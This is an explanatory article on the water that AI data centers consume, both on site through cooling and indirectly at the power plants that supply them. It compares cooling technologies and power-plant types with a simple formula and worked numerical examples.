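# Indirect water use by AI data centers: when power generation consumes more water than cooling

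## What the October 2026 research said and how data center water is counted

Data centers are buildings full of servers that store data, run internet services and, increasingly, train and operate artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, and many data centers remove that heat by evaporating water. Most of the power plants that supply them also need water, because they make steam to drive turbines and then have to cool that steam. So a data center consumes water on its own site and also at power plants that may be many miles away.

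Bloomberg published *AI's Water Strain Includes Surging Demand From Electricity Use* (Woody and Chediak, 2026) on 13 October 2026, and the Los Angeles Times also carried it. Woody and Chediak argued that the water-saving cooling systems now offered in dry places such as Arizona leave most of the industry's water consumption untouched, because most of it occurs in generating electricity. This off-site consumption, they said, is growing fast. Their main figure was a University of Michigan estimate that off-site water would add 14 billion gallons a year to the consumption of three large AI data centers planned for Michigan. Shaolei Ren, a professor at the University of California, Riverside, who studies data center water, told them that indirect use "oftentimes is significantly higher than the direct water usage". They also cited Meta, one of the few companies to publish its indirect consumption,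 which made up about 96% of the 21 billion gallons it consumed in 2024.

A US gallon is 3.785 litres, and a cubic metre is 1,000 litres, or about 264 gallons. Fourteen billion gallons is therefore 53 billion litres, or 53 million cubic metres.

The Michigan figure is an odd illustration of the claim it accompanies, because the three sites consumed more water directly than indirectly. *Data Center Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (Alston, Love and Haider, 2026) puts their direct consumption at 70.7 million cubic metres a year and their indirect consumption at 53.4 million. This does not make Ren wrong, since "oftentimes" does not mean "always", but it does mean that which is larger has to be worked out case by case. A short formula does that, once its terms are clear.

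### Direct, indirect and embodied water

Direct water use is the water a data center uses on its own property. At sites that cool by evaporation, most of it goes to cooling, and much less goes to humidifying the server halls and supplying restrooms and kitchens.

Indirect water use is the water that goes into generating the data center's electricity, but sources differ on what else it includes. In *Estimating data center water use*, a review of 31 earlier studies, Masanet (2026) separates water used at the power plant from water used further upstream, such as for refining oil, cleaning coal or manufacturing solar panels. Alston and colleagues count only what generators consume while they run. In *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a brief for the Pacific Institute, a water research organisation, Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) also include water used by chip factories. Counting electricity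 generation alone is more useful for comparing cooling systems or power supplies, because this water use rises and falls with the electricity a site buys, while the water used to make a chip is fixed once the chip exists.

The third kind is usually called embodied water, and it covers the water used to make chips, servers and buildings. In *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, a paper from Ren's group, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) spread it over the life of the equipment. If making a set of servers took *W* litres and the servers last five years, each year of operation is assigned *W*/5. They left embodied water out of their case study because there was too little public data. It may be large. They note that Apple attributes 99% of its water footprint to its supply chain. Corporate reports often use carbon accounting labels instead, with scope 1 for direct use, scope 2 for electricity and scope 3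 for the supply chain.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Water use can mean withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, or consumption, which is the part that isn't returned. Suppose a coal plant pumps 100 litres of river water through its cooling system for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) it generates, returns 99 litres a few degrees warmer, and loses the other litre to evaporation. For each kWh a data center buys from this plant, its indirect water use is 100 litres measured as withdrawal or 1 litre measured as consumption.

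Those figures are invented, but withdrawal can also far exceed consumption at real power plants. The published rates Masanet collected range from 0 to more than 200 litres per kWh for withdrawal but stay below 5 for consumption. Li and colleagues cite US grid averages of 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed per kWh.

The gap between withdrawal and consumption is much smaller at the data center. Li and colleagues estimate that a cooling tower with good-quality water evaporates roughly 80% of what it takes in, and Cooley and Shimabuku found a median of 74% across 36 data centers that reported both quantities. Moving from consumption to withdrawal therefore multiplies direct use by about 1.3 and indirect use, on the US averages, by about 14, which can make indirect use look overwhelming. Comparing withdrawals at the power plant with consumption at the data center exaggerates indirect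 use even more. Readers often cannot tell when a comparison does this because, as Cooley and Shimabuku complain, many published figures give only "water use".

Consumption is the fairer basis for comparing a data center with the power plants that supply it, because it measures the water that people downstream lose. Withdrawal is useful for measuring how much a plant depends on its river and how much it competes with other users for water.

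### Three ratios and one formula

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data center's total electricity use divided by the electricity use of its IT equipment (servers, storage and networking). A PUE of 1.2 means that for each kilowatt-hour the IT equipment uses, another 0.2 kWh goes to cooling, fans, pumps and losses in the power equipment. The minimum is 1.0. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's update of its national model, estimates an average PUE of 1.145 in 2024 for US facilities that serve AI equipment, against 1.45 for all US data centers.

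Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity. *Water Usage Effectiveness (WUE)* (Patterson, Azevedo and colleagues, 2011) proposed the measure for the Green Grid, an industry group, as a companion to PUE. Despite the name, a lower WUE is better. Cooley and Shimabuku quote a modelled US average of 0.36 litres per kWh for 2023, but single sites can differ greatly from it. EPRI (2025), the US electric power industry's research institute, found reported values from 0.1 to 9.0. Some operators calculate WUE from the water they withdraw and others from the water they consume, and only WUE based on consumption belongs in an estimate of consumption.

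The water intensity of electricity is the litres of water power plants consume per kilowatt-hour generated. Papers also call it the energy water intensity factor (EWIF), water consumption intensity (WCI) or water consumption factor (WCF). Analysts usually calculate a grid's intensity as a weighted average. If three quarters of the electricity comes from plants that consume 2 litres per kWh and one quarter from wind farms that consume practically none, the intensity is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1.5 litres per kWh. These averages depend heavily on how the analyst treats evaporation from hydropower reservoirs. Li and colleagues used 3.14 litres per kWh for the United States and noted that the Berkeley laboratory's 2024 report had 4.35.

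The three ratios do not share a denominator. WUE counts water per kilowatt-hour of *IT* electricity, but a power plant has to supply *all* the electricity of the site, fans and chillers included. PUE converts the one into the other:

- direct water = IT electricity × WUE
- total site electricity = IT electricity × PUE
- indirect water = IT electricity × PUE × water intensity of electricity

Adding the direct and indirect parts gives the formula behind nearly every estimate in the field:

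$$\text{water} = \text{IT electricity} \times (\text{WUE} + \text{PUE} \times \text{water intensity of electricity})$$

Li and colleagues apply the formula to a single AI model, OpenAI's GPT-3, using annual averages for PUE and WUE. Masanet writes it as a sum over time periods and types of data center, for one region at a time. *Balancing Bits and Drops* (2026), a study of managing data centers under water stress, uses the same two terms. Alston and colleagues keep the direct term but replace the grid average with figures for the particular generators that raise their output when a new data center connects.

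### When indirect use exceeds direct use

IT electricity multiplies both terms, so it drops out of the comparison. Indirect use is larger than direct use whenever

$$\text{PUE} \times \text{water intensity of electricity} > \text{WUE}$$

Data centers with the same three ratios have the same split, whatever their size.

Suppose a hypothetical data center has a PUE of 1.15, close to Smith and colleagues' average for AI, and a WUE of 0.4 litres per kWh, and its grid consumes 1.5 litres per kWh. For each kilowatt-hour the IT equipment uses, the data center consumes 0.4 litres of water on site and power plants consume about 1.7 litres (1.15 × 1.5), so indirect use is a little over four times direct use. If the IT equipment draws a steady 100 megawatts, annual water use is about 350,000 cubic metres (93 million gallons) on site and 1.5 million cubic metres (400 million gallons) at the power plants.

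The table changes one input at a time to show what would reverse the order. Its last two columns are in litres per kWh of IT electricity.

| Case | PUE | WUE | Water intensity | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.15 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.73 |
| Perfect PUE | 1.00 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| Heavy evaporative cooling | 1.15 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.73 |
| Grid with little water use | 1.15 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

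Lowering PUE cannot make on-site water use exceed indirect use in this example. Even with no overhead, the power plants consume 1.5 litres per kWh, compared with 0.4 on site. Because PUE never falls below 1.0, indirect use is larger on any grid whose water intensity is above the site's WUE. With PUE at 1.15, on-site use becomes larger if WUE rises above 1.73 litres per kWh, more than four times its starting value, or if the grid's water intensity falls below 0.4 ÷ 1.15, about 0.35 litres per kWh.

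Neither is far-fetched. Cooley and Shimabuku quote the 1.8 in the third row for AI data centers specifically, reasoning that denser servers need more cooling. It is doubtful that this figure will hold, because liquid-cooled servers can run warm enough for outside air alone to cool them in many climates, and Masanet expects this to lower WUE at AI sites. The national averages for 2030 that Masanet found in studies of the United States range from a WUE of 2.5 with a PUE of 1.75 in one source to a WUE of 0.22 with a PUE of 1.04 in another. Dividing WUE by PUE gives the water intensity of electricity at which direct and indirect use are equal, which is 1.43 litres per kWh for the first pair and 0.21 for the second. A moderately clean grid would be enough to make direct use larger in the first case, but in the second, indirect use would be much larger on almost any grid with thermoelectric plants.

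Most published inputs support Ren's remark. Li and colleagues tabulated Microsoft's PUE and WUE, some of them projections for sites then under construction, alongside regional water intensities, and indirect use exceeded direct use in every location. The US average was 3.7 litres indirect and 0.55 direct. The two were closest in Indonesia, at 3.0 and 1.9. Cooley and Shimabuku report that indirect consumption is 2.4 to 12 times direct consumption in the studies available to them. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, also gives a ratio of 12, which it takes from the Berkeley laboratory. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) adds that the choice of cooling system matters less to the total as the grid's water intensity rises, which follows from the formula.

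In the Michigan estimate, on-site water use exceeds use at the generators because of the inputs. Alston and colleagues assumed evaporative cooling at all three sites. Their totals, divided by the 36.2 billion kWh that the sites buy in a year, come to 1.95 litres per kWh on site and 1.47 litres per kWh at the generators. If the same buildings ran on a grid that used 3.14 litres per kWh, the US average in Li and colleagues, indirect use would be well above on-site use.

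The test compares volumes of water without considering quality. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers and public water systems, notes that indirect use is typically larger, but that it seldom competes directly with a town's supply because power plants mostly take water that is not fit to drink. A high indirect share also doesn't necessarily mean high total consumption. Meta's share is 96% partly because it uses little water on site. According to *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026), a survey that Amazon Web Services funded, Amazon and Meta have the lowest WUE among the large operators that publish one. If the hypothetical data center above stopped using evaporative cooling, and its PUE rose from 1.15 to 1.3 because the new coolers need more electricity, its indirect share would rise from 81% to 100% and its indirect use from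 1.73 to 1.95 litres per kWh. Its total use would still fall from 2.13 to 1.95 litres per kWh. The actual rise in PUE depends on the cooling equipment and the climate.

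## Water used on site for cooling, and its trade with electricity

A data center's cooling system determines its WUE and much of the amount by which its PUE exceeds 1.0. Operators have usually had to accept an increase in one metric to reduce the other. Whether replacing evaporative cooling saves water overall depends on how much extra electricity the replacement needs, which varies widely between cooling systems.

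### Where water circulates and where it evaporates

Masanet follows the heat through three loops. In the server loop, the racks' heat passes into either air, which fans blow past the components, or a liquid, which pumps push through metal plates mounted on the processors. A heat exchanger transfers this heat to the chilled-water loop without mixing the fluids. The chilled water then runs to a chiller, a refrigeration machine that cools it again. The chiller's compressor needs electricity because it moves heat from the chilled water to the warmer outdoor loop, which carries the heat away. At many conventional sites, the outdoor loop ends in a cooling tower, which sprays warm water down through a rising stream of outside air. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest returns to the chiller at a lower temperature.

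The water in the chilled-water loop, and any water in the server loop of liquid-cooled racks, circulates without evaporating. Nearly all the evaporation happens outdoors, in the cooling tower. Humidifiers evaporate a little more, and some sites cool the air entering the server hall by misting water into it, a method called adiabatic cooling.

A "closed loop" recirculates its fluid, but the term doesn't specify how the heat is finally removed. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) points out that liquid-cooled racks with a sealed server loop can be in a building that releases its heat through an open tower. Even a closed outdoor loop can consume water. A closed-circuit cooling tower keeps its coolant inside a coil but sprays other water over the outside, where it evaporates. Some dry coolers also mist the incoming air on hot days.

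Sealed loops need water for the first fill and after an occasional flush. Masanet estimates that the first fill of the chilled-water loop takes at most about 1.5 million litres in a data center with 100 megawatts of IT equipment. The hypothetical 100-megawatt site in the previous section consumed that much on site in a day and a half, so the fill is very small compared with evaporation.

### Why a kilowatt-hour of heat takes about 1.5 litres

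Evaporating a litre of water at around 30 °C absorbs about 2.43 megajoules, a quantity called the latent heat of vaporisation. One kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules. If evaporation carries away all the heat, then

$$\frac{3.6 \text{ MJ per kWh}}{2.43 \text{ MJ per litre}} \approx 1.5 \text{ litres per kWh}$$

A real tower can evaporate more than this for each kilowatt-hour of IT electricity because it also has to remove the heat produced by the chiller's compressor. If the compressor uses 0.2 kWh for each kilowatt-hour of server heat, the tower has to remove 1.2 kWh of heat, which takes 1.8 litres of water. This matches the industry average for evaporative cooling reported in a presentation at WRRC (2026), an Arizona conference on water and technology. In cool weather the tower evaporates less, because cold air carries off part of the heat by warming up.

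Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so operators regularly drain some of the water, called blowdown, and replace it. *Sustainable Data Centers* (Weller and Nichols, 2026), a modelling study by the engineering firm Tetra Tech, assumes that a cooling tower takes in three times as much water as it drains. At that ratio, two thirds of the intake evaporates, so evaporating 1.5 litres requires an intake of about 2.2 litres.

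### Wet and dry systems compared

The weather limits wet and dry systems differently. A dry cooler blows outside air over a closed coil, so it cannot make the coolant colder than the air's ordinary temperature, called the dry-bulb temperature. Evaporation can cool water further, towards the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet wick. In dry air, the wet-bulb temperature may be many degrees lower.

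| System | How heat leaves the building | Limiting temperature | Water consumed on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chiller with cooling tower | Water evaporates in the tower | Wet-bulb | High |
| Air-cooled chiller | Fans blow outside air over the chiller's hot coil | Dry-bulb | Almost none |
| Outside-air cooling | Filtered outside air passes through the server hall, with misting on warm days | Dry-bulb, then wet-bulb when misting | Low |
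| Dry cooler | Fans blow outside air over a coil of coolant | Dry-bulb | None after filling |
| Hybrid cooler | Works as a dry cooler, with misting or spray on hot days | Dry-bulb, then wet-bulb when wet | Medium |

Dry systems have usually needed more electricity because their chillers have to push heat out at a higher temperature. Suppose the chilled water is at 15 °C on a hot desert afternoon. The hot side of the chiller might be at 30 °C with a cooling tower, but might have to reach 50 °C with an air-cooled coil. For a theoretically perfect chiller, the work needed to move one unit of heat is the temperature difference divided by the cold temperature in kelvin. That comes to 15/288, or 5%, with the tower and 35/288, or 12%, with the coil. Real chillers need considerably more work in both cases, but air-cooled ones still need more than those with towers. Dry systems also use more fan power,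 because a dry coil needs more air and fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* reports that evaporative systems use 25–35% less peak cooling power in summer than dry ones.

Cooling with outside air is an exception to the trade because it lets the operator switch off the chiller, which saves both the compressor's electricity and the water that would have evaporated to remove the compressor's heat. Chen and Wemhoff (2023), in *The sustainability benefits of economization in data centers containing chilled water systems*, simulated a small data center at 925 US locations. Adding outside-air cooling and equipment that uses cold weather to pre-cool the chilled water lowered PUE by 11% and WUE by 22% on average. Climate limits how often this works, and a site that can't rely on it all year still needs chillers.

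For liquid-cooled racks, the trade between water and electricity is smaller than often assumed. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated evaporative and dry cooling in 57 cities, with coolant entering the racks at 20 to 50 °C. PUE ranged from 1.074 to 1.182 with evaporative cooling and from 1.071 to 1.191 with dry cooling. Dry cooling had the lower PUE in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and coolant temperature. Its WUE was zero, while the WUE of evaporative cooling ranged from 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kWh, with a median of 1.21.

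That last result depends partly on the simulation's assumptions. The simulation gave equal weight to every coolant temperature up to 50 °C, and many of those are warm enough to make chillers unnecessary. It also ran the evaporative systems' spray pumps continuously, so they used electricity even when slow fans would have been enough. An operator who turned the pumps off in cool weather would use less electricity. The ranges describe efficient new buildings with liquid-cooled racks, so they are a poor guide to an older data center that replaces its cooling tower with air-cooled chillers. *Balancing Bits and Drops* tested much larger electricity penalties for such a switch, from a PUE of 1.2 with evaporative cooling to as high as 2.0 with dry cooling.

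Many sites can switch between wet and dry cooling during the year. When Zhang and colleagues raised the outdoor temperature above which the evaporative equipment runs wet from 1 °C to 20 °C, the median WUE fell from 1.21 to 0.37. At a threshold of 30 °C, it was 0.03. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites measurements from a two-year trial at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, where a hybrid system also lowered WUE, from 1.27 to 0.70, without worsening energy performance. The drawback is that a hybrid system uses its water on the hottest days, when city supplies are also under the most strain.

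### When a switch to dry cooling lowers total water

The formula from the previous section gives the condition. Write *w* for the water intensity of electricity, in litres per kWh. For each kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, total water is WUE + PUE × *w*, a sum that Chen and Wemhoff call source WUE. Switching from wet to dry cooling lowers the total if

$$\text{WUE}_{\text{wet}} + \text{PUE}_{\text{wet}} \times w > \text{WUE}_{\text{dry}} + \text{PUE}_{\text{dry}} \times w$$

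Moving the WUE terms to one side and the PUE terms to the other gives

$$\text{WUE}_{\text{wet}} - \text{WUE}_{\text{dry}} > (\text{PUE}_{\text{dry}} - \text{PUE}_{\text{wet}}) \times w$$

The left side is the water saved on site, and the right side is the water that power plants consume to generate the extra electricity. Only the increase in PUE counts, because the servers need the rest of the electricity under either cooling system.

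At a US average water intensity of 3.14 litres per kWh, if dry cooling raises PUE from 1.2 to 1.5, power plants consume another 0.94 litres per kWh of IT electricity. The switch then saves water only at a site whose WUE was above 0.94. A rise to 2.0 would add 2.5 litres, which is close to the highest WUE that Zhang and colleagues simulated anywhere. With increases that large, dry cooling would mostly move water consumption to the power plants and increase the total. A PUE increase of 0.05, which is closer to the differences in their simulations, adds only 0.16 litres.

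Another way to apply the test is to divide the water that dry cooling saves on site by the extra electricity it uses. Dry cooling consumes less water in total if the result is higher than *w*. Mokkapati and Das (2026), in *When Does Adiabatic Cooling Outperform Dry Cooling?*, calculated this ratio for twelve cities in the western United States. Coolers that mist the incoming air used 30 to 210 litres on site for every kilowatt-hour they saved, while the regional grids consumed 1.63 to 7.31 litres per kilowatt-hour generated. Misting therefore increased total water use, although it cut the coolers' electricity use by a median of 30%.

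Mokkapati works for a manufacturer of cooling equipment, and the model relies on the company's unpublished test data. The margin is also wide partly because neither system had a chiller, so misting could save only fan power, and because the comparison counted all the misted water as consumed. Replacing a tower and its water-cooled chiller with an air-cooled chiller increases electricity use much more for each liter of water saved, so the margin is narrower.

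### The Phoenix study

Phoenix's very hot summers make dry cooling difficult, while its dry air suits evaporative cooling. *Energy and water dynamics in data center cooling* (Karimi, Shinh and colleagues, 2025) modelled air-cooled chillers, water-cooled chillers and evaporative cooling there for every hour of the year. Air-cooled chillers used the most electricity and the most "source water", while water-cooled chillers used the most water on site. Evaporative cooling with outside air could provide enough cooling for only 64% of the year.

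Woody and Chediak reported in the Los Angeles Times that, according to a study co-authored by Kerri Hickenbottom of the University of Arizona, systems with air-cooled chillers in the Phoenix area can indirectly consume more than 2.5 times as much water as systems with water-cooled chillers. The comparison leaves out the on-site water that air-cooled systems save, so it cannot show which type of system consumes more water in total.

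The figure probably leaves out the servers' electricity too. With the same servers and grid, indirect water use for the whole data center is proportional to PUE, so a ratio of 2.5 would mean a PUE rising from, say, 1.2 to 3.0. The ratio is much more plausible for the cooling equipment alone. It is close to the result for the idealised chiller above, which needed 2.3 times as much work with an air-cooled coil.

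"Source water" is also easy to misread. Karimi and colleagues found that outside-air cooling cut both the energy and the source water of air-cooled chillers by about 22%. Equal reductions would be expected if the term means the water used to generate the electricity, but source WUE as Chen and Wemhoff define it also includes on-site water. Mokkapati and Das report that a Phoenix case study led by Karimi found a lower value on this combined measure for air-cooled facilities than for evaporatively cooled ones, so the air-cooled facilities used less water in total even though their higher PUE raised indirect use.

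Switching to cooling that uses no water on site can reduce total water use while raising the indirect share. Suppose a Phoenix data center with water-cooled chillers has a WUE of 1.8 litres per kWh and a PUE of 1.20, of which cooling accounts for 0.16. If the switch multiplies the cooling part by 2.5, to 0.40, PUE rises to 1.44. Mokkapati and Das put the water intensity of the Arizona–New Mexico grid at 1.63 litres per kWh, so the extra 0.24 kWh per kWh of IT electricity consumes 0.39 litres at the power plants. The saving on site is more than four times as large. Total water use falls from 3.76 to 2.35 litres per kWh of IT electricity, while the indirect share rises from 52% to 100%.

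The indirect share rises because the site no longer uses water for cooling, as with the hypothetical site in the previous section. In Alston and colleagues' Michigan model, designs that used less water directly generally had lower total water use and a higher indirect share.

In the Phoenix example, the switch would stop saving water if the grid's water intensity rose above 1.8 ÷ 0.24, or 7.5 litres per kWh. SPX Cooling, a cooling-tower manufacturer, defends towers by pointing to the water that power plants use, but with these inputs its argument would hold only above that intensity. An estimate can be that high if it attributes a large amount of reservoir evaporation to hydropower. Mokkapati and Das's figure of 7.31 for the hydropower-heavy Northwest includes this evaporation, and at that intensity the switch would save almost nothing.

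### Warm liquid for AI racks

Much of the electricity penalty comes from chillers, which a data center can leave off whenever outside air alone can cool the servers' coolant enough. This is possible more often if the servers can use warmer coolant. Masanet gives the example of liquid entering the racks at 45 °C. As a rule of thumb, a dry cooler can bring its coolant to within 5 °C of the outside air temperature, so it could supply these racks without a chiller until the air reached 40 °C. If the racks needed coolant at 25 °C, the data center would need a chiller once the air rose above 20 °C.

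Liquid can be this warm because it removes heat from a chip far better than air does. Zhang and colleagues note that Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips can take water at up to 45 °C. In their simulations, dry coolers at that temperature could run without chillers for at least 99.5% of the year across 77% of the world's land area. Meeting that threshold in every climate zone required 49 °C water with dry coolers and 33 °C water with evaporative systems. They estimate that current liquid-cooled systems, whether evaporative or dry, have a PUE of 1.07–1.08 when the chillers are off.

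The table extends the Phoenix example. It gives the warm-liquid site a PUE of 1.19, the top of the range that Zhang and colleagues simulated for dry cooling. Water is in litres per kWh of IT electricity.

| Cooling in the Phoenix example | PUE | Direct | Indirect | Total | Indirect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chiller and tower | 1.20 | 1.80 | 1.96 | 3.76 | 52% |
| Air-cooled chiller | 1.44 | 0 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 100% |
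| Warm liquid and dry cooler | 1.19 | 0 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 100% |

Cooling with warm liquid lets a site stop evaporating water without increasing water consumption at power plants. This is harder in Phoenix, where the average daily high in summer has reached 42 °C in recent years, above Masanet's 40 °C limit. Mokkapati and Das found that dry coolers in Phoenix and Las Vegas could not deliver coolant at 41.7 °C in the hot conditions for which engineers size equipment. Such sites need misting or a chiller for the hottest hours, but misting for a few hundred hours a year uses far less water than running a cooling tower in every season.

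Liquid also doesn't remove all the heat. Weller and Nichols assume that it removes 80% and that air, which has to be cooler, removes the other 20%. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* mentions a large data center that uses dry coolers for its liquid-cooled AI servers and evaporative assistance for the rest. In a simulation for Tampa, *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026) paired a warm-water loop and dry cooler with an air-cooled chiller for the remaining room heat. This combination had a higher PUE than a conventional chilled-water plant in only 9% of the year's hours, and never by more than 0.023. All of those hours came in cool, dry weather with the servers at a quarter of full load, when the dry cooler had little heat to remove from the liquid and the conventional chiller was at its most efficient.

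Warmer chips also leak more current, so they draw more power for the same work. Using measurements from current processors, Zhang and colleagues found that total electricity use with evaporative cooling was lowest at a coolant temperature of 31 °C in Hong Kong and only 21 °C in San Francisco. Above those temperatures, the servers' extra consumption exceeded the savings in cooling, even though PUE kept falling. PUE does not reflect this loss because the extra server power counts as IT electricity and enlarges the denominator. WUE has the same flaw, which is one reason *The Water Footprint of Data Center Workloads*, by Lei, Lu and colleagues, measures water per unit of computing work instead.

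The wet-to-dry inequality also assumes that IT electricity stays the same. If warm coolant raised it by 3%, the warm-liquid site in the table would consume about 0.06 litres more water for each kilowatt-hour the servers used before, far less than the 1.8 litres saved on site. The increase would matter more for the electricity bill, because 3% of a large AI data center's IT load may be as much electricity as efficient cooling saves. Zhang and colleagues expect better chip cooling to reduce the effect, but it is unclear whether Rubin chips draw more power at 45 °C.

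### What operators say about their newer designs

Data centers in Arizona are moving from evaporative cooling to air-cooled chillers, according to the WRRC presentation, and the large operators describe similar plans. Microsoft told Woody and Chediak that it had cut on-site water use per kilowatt-hour by 90% since the early 2000s, and that liquid-cooling designs should save 33 million gallons (125 million litres) a year at each facility. If the new design needed an extra 40 million kWh a year at a facility, a steady load of about 4.5 megawatts, power plants on a grid that consumes 3.14 litres per kWh would consume as much water as the design saved. Microsoft gave no figure for its indirect water use, so the net saving cannot be calculated from its statement.

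Amazon reported a 52% improvement in water efficiency since 2021 and told Grist that it uses water only when it needs to. Meta said in the same article that it uses zero-water systems "depending on local conditions" such as climate and access to power. These claims cover only on-site water. The Water Desk's *Data centers a small, but growing factor in Arizona’s water budget* makes the same qualification about designs from Microsoft and the data center company CyrusOne, which consume little or no water directly.

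Google has been more open about the extra electricity that air cooling uses. It chose air cooling for a campus in Mesa, Arizona, because it considered the Colorado River watershed to be in poor health. Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure strategy and sustainability, told Latitude Media that the campus would use more energy as a result, and that Google would have to work hard to solve that problem on the region's grid.

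## How power plants consume water

Generating the extra electricity that Google's air-cooled campus in Mesa needs could consume 2.5 litres of water per kilowatt-hour or practically none, depending on the power plant. For most plants, the figure depends on how they get rid of waste heat. Hydropower estimates range from zero to more than 80 litres per kWh, mainly because analysts count evaporation from reservoirs differently.

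### From boiler to condenser

A thermoelectric plant boils water in a closed circuit, using heat from a furnace in a coal plant or from the reactor in a nuclear plant. High-pressure steam expands through a turbine, which turns a generator. The spent steam enters the condenser, a large chamber crossed by thousands of tubes carrying cold water. The steam condenses on the outside of the tubes, and a pump returns the water to the boiler.

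Most power plants discard more heat through the condenser than they turn into electricity, but the turbine cannot work well without the condenser. Steam shrinks to a tiny fraction of its volume when it condenses, which leaves a near-vacuum at the turbine's exhaust. This increases the pressure drop across the turbine, so the steam does more work. Colder cooling water lowers the condenser pressure further, so the plant gets more electricity from the same fuel.

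A steam plant recirculates its boiler water and needs only small top-ups. Most of the water it consumes comes from a separate stream that runs through the condenser tubes.

### Once-through, tower and dry cooling

A plant with once-through cooling pumps water from a river, lake or sea through the condenser and discharges it warmer. *Operational water consumption and withdrawal factors for electricity generating technologies* (Macknick, Newmark and colleagues, 2012) compiles estimates that many later studies still use. Its median withdrawal for once-through nuclear plants is 44,350 gallons per megawatt-hour, or 168 litres per kWh. The waste heat from a typical reactor would warm that much water by about 10 °C.

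In power plants with once-through cooling, hardly any of the cooling water evaporates inside the plant. The river or lake that receives the warmed water loses the extra heat later, partly by evaporation and partly by radiating heat and warming the air. Median consumption for these plants is therefore only about 1.0 litre per kWh.

A cooling tower at a power plant works like one at a data center, so the plant withdraws only enough water to replace what it loses to evaporation and blowdown. Nuclear plants with towers withdraw a median of 4.2 litres per kilowatt-hour and consume a median of 2.5. Compared with once-through cooling, a tower cuts withdrawal by a factor of 40 but multiplies consumption by 2.5, because evaporation carries off most of the heat.

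Once-through plants explain much of the gap between the US power sector's share of freshwater withdrawals and its share of consumption. Averyt, Macknick and colleagues (2013), in *Water use for electricity in the United States*, put those shares at 41% and 3% in 2008. These plants also need a river that is deep and cool enough. During the 2007 drought in the US Southeast, plants including Browns Ferry in Alabama faced cutbacks or shutdowns because their discharges exceeded legal temperature limits or falling water levels threatened their intakes.

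Plants with cooling towers depend less on large water withdrawals than plants with once-through cooling, which California and New York have moved against because of its environmental effects. But Macknick and colleagues point out that replacing a coastal plant that uses seawater with an inland plant that has a cooling tower raises freshwater consumption, even though it lowers total withdrawals.

Some plants cool with a purpose-built pond, which can behave like either system depending on how the operator runs it. The published figures for ponds are poor. The review gives a median of 779 gallons per megawatt-hour for one common type of coal plant and 42 for another, and the difference between their boilers is much too small to explain that gap.

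Dry cooling sends the steam through finned tubes while fans blow outside air over them. A combined-cycle gas plant cooled this way consumes about 0.01 litres of water per kWh. Dry cooling cannot cool the condenser as much as a cooling tower can, so the pressure drop across the turbine is smaller and the plant generates less electricity. The average annual loss of output in the US is 6.8% for nuclear plants, 6.9% for coal and other fossil steam plants, and 1.7% for combined-cycle plants, according to Environmental Protection Agency figures cited by Macknick and colleagues.

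Replacing even the larger losses of electricity takes little water. A modern coal plant with a cooling tower consumes about 1.9 litres per kWh. If dry cooling eliminated nearly all of that but reduced output by 0.07 kWh for every kWh, a second coal plant with a tower could make up the lost electricity by consuming 0.13 litres. The obstacle is money, because a dry-cooled plant costs more to build and sells less electricity. For solar plants that run on steam, the review reports that dry cooling raises the cost of electricity by 3–8%.

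### Why combined-cycle gas plants consume less

A plant's water consumption follows from how much heat reaches its condenser. Call its efficiency *η*, the fraction of the fuel's heat that becomes electricity, and let *s* be the fraction that leaves in exhaust gases. Generating one kilowatt-hour takes 1/*η* kWh of heat. Subtracting the exhaust and the electricity itself leaves

$$\text{heat to condenser} = \frac{1 - s}{\eta} - 1$$

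in kilowatt-hours of heat per kilowatt-hour generated. Each of those takes about 1.5 litres of water to remove by evaporation, the figure derived for data center towers. The table applies this to four kinds of plant, using round numbers for efficiency and exhaust losses.

| Plant | Efficiency | Heat lost in exhaust | Heat to condenser (kWh per kWh) | Water to evaporate it (litres per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
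| Nuclear | 33% | 0% | 2.03 | 3.0 |
| Coal | 38% | 12% | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 55% | 15% | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Simple gas turbine | 35% | 65% | 0 | 0 |

Nuclear plants consume the most water per unit of electricity because their steam is cooler than a coal plant's, which makes them less efficient, and because they have no chimney to carry off part of the heat.

A combined-cycle plant generates electricity twice from the same fuel. Burning gas drives one turbine directly, and the hot exhaust boils water to make steam for a second. Only the steam turbine, which typically supplies about a third of the output, needs a condenser, so dry cooling costs these plants little.

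A simple gas turbine leaves out the steam stage and releases all its waste heat into the air as hot exhaust. It burns more fuel per kilowatt-hour but needs no condenser, so it consumes almost no water unless the operator injects some to reduce pollution or mists the incoming air.

The estimates in the table are close to the published medians for plants with cooling towers, which are 2.5 litres for nuclear, 1.9 for an efficient type of coal plant and 0.8 for combined-cycle gas. Real towers evaporate somewhat less water than the formula predicts because part of the heat warms the passing air. At coal plants, the water used by scrubbers to remove sulphur from the flue gas partly offsets this.

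"Gas" is too broad a category for estimating water consumption. Older plants that burn gas under a boiler, with no gas turbine, consume a median of 3.1 litres per kWh, four times as much as combined-cycle plants and more than nuclear plants.

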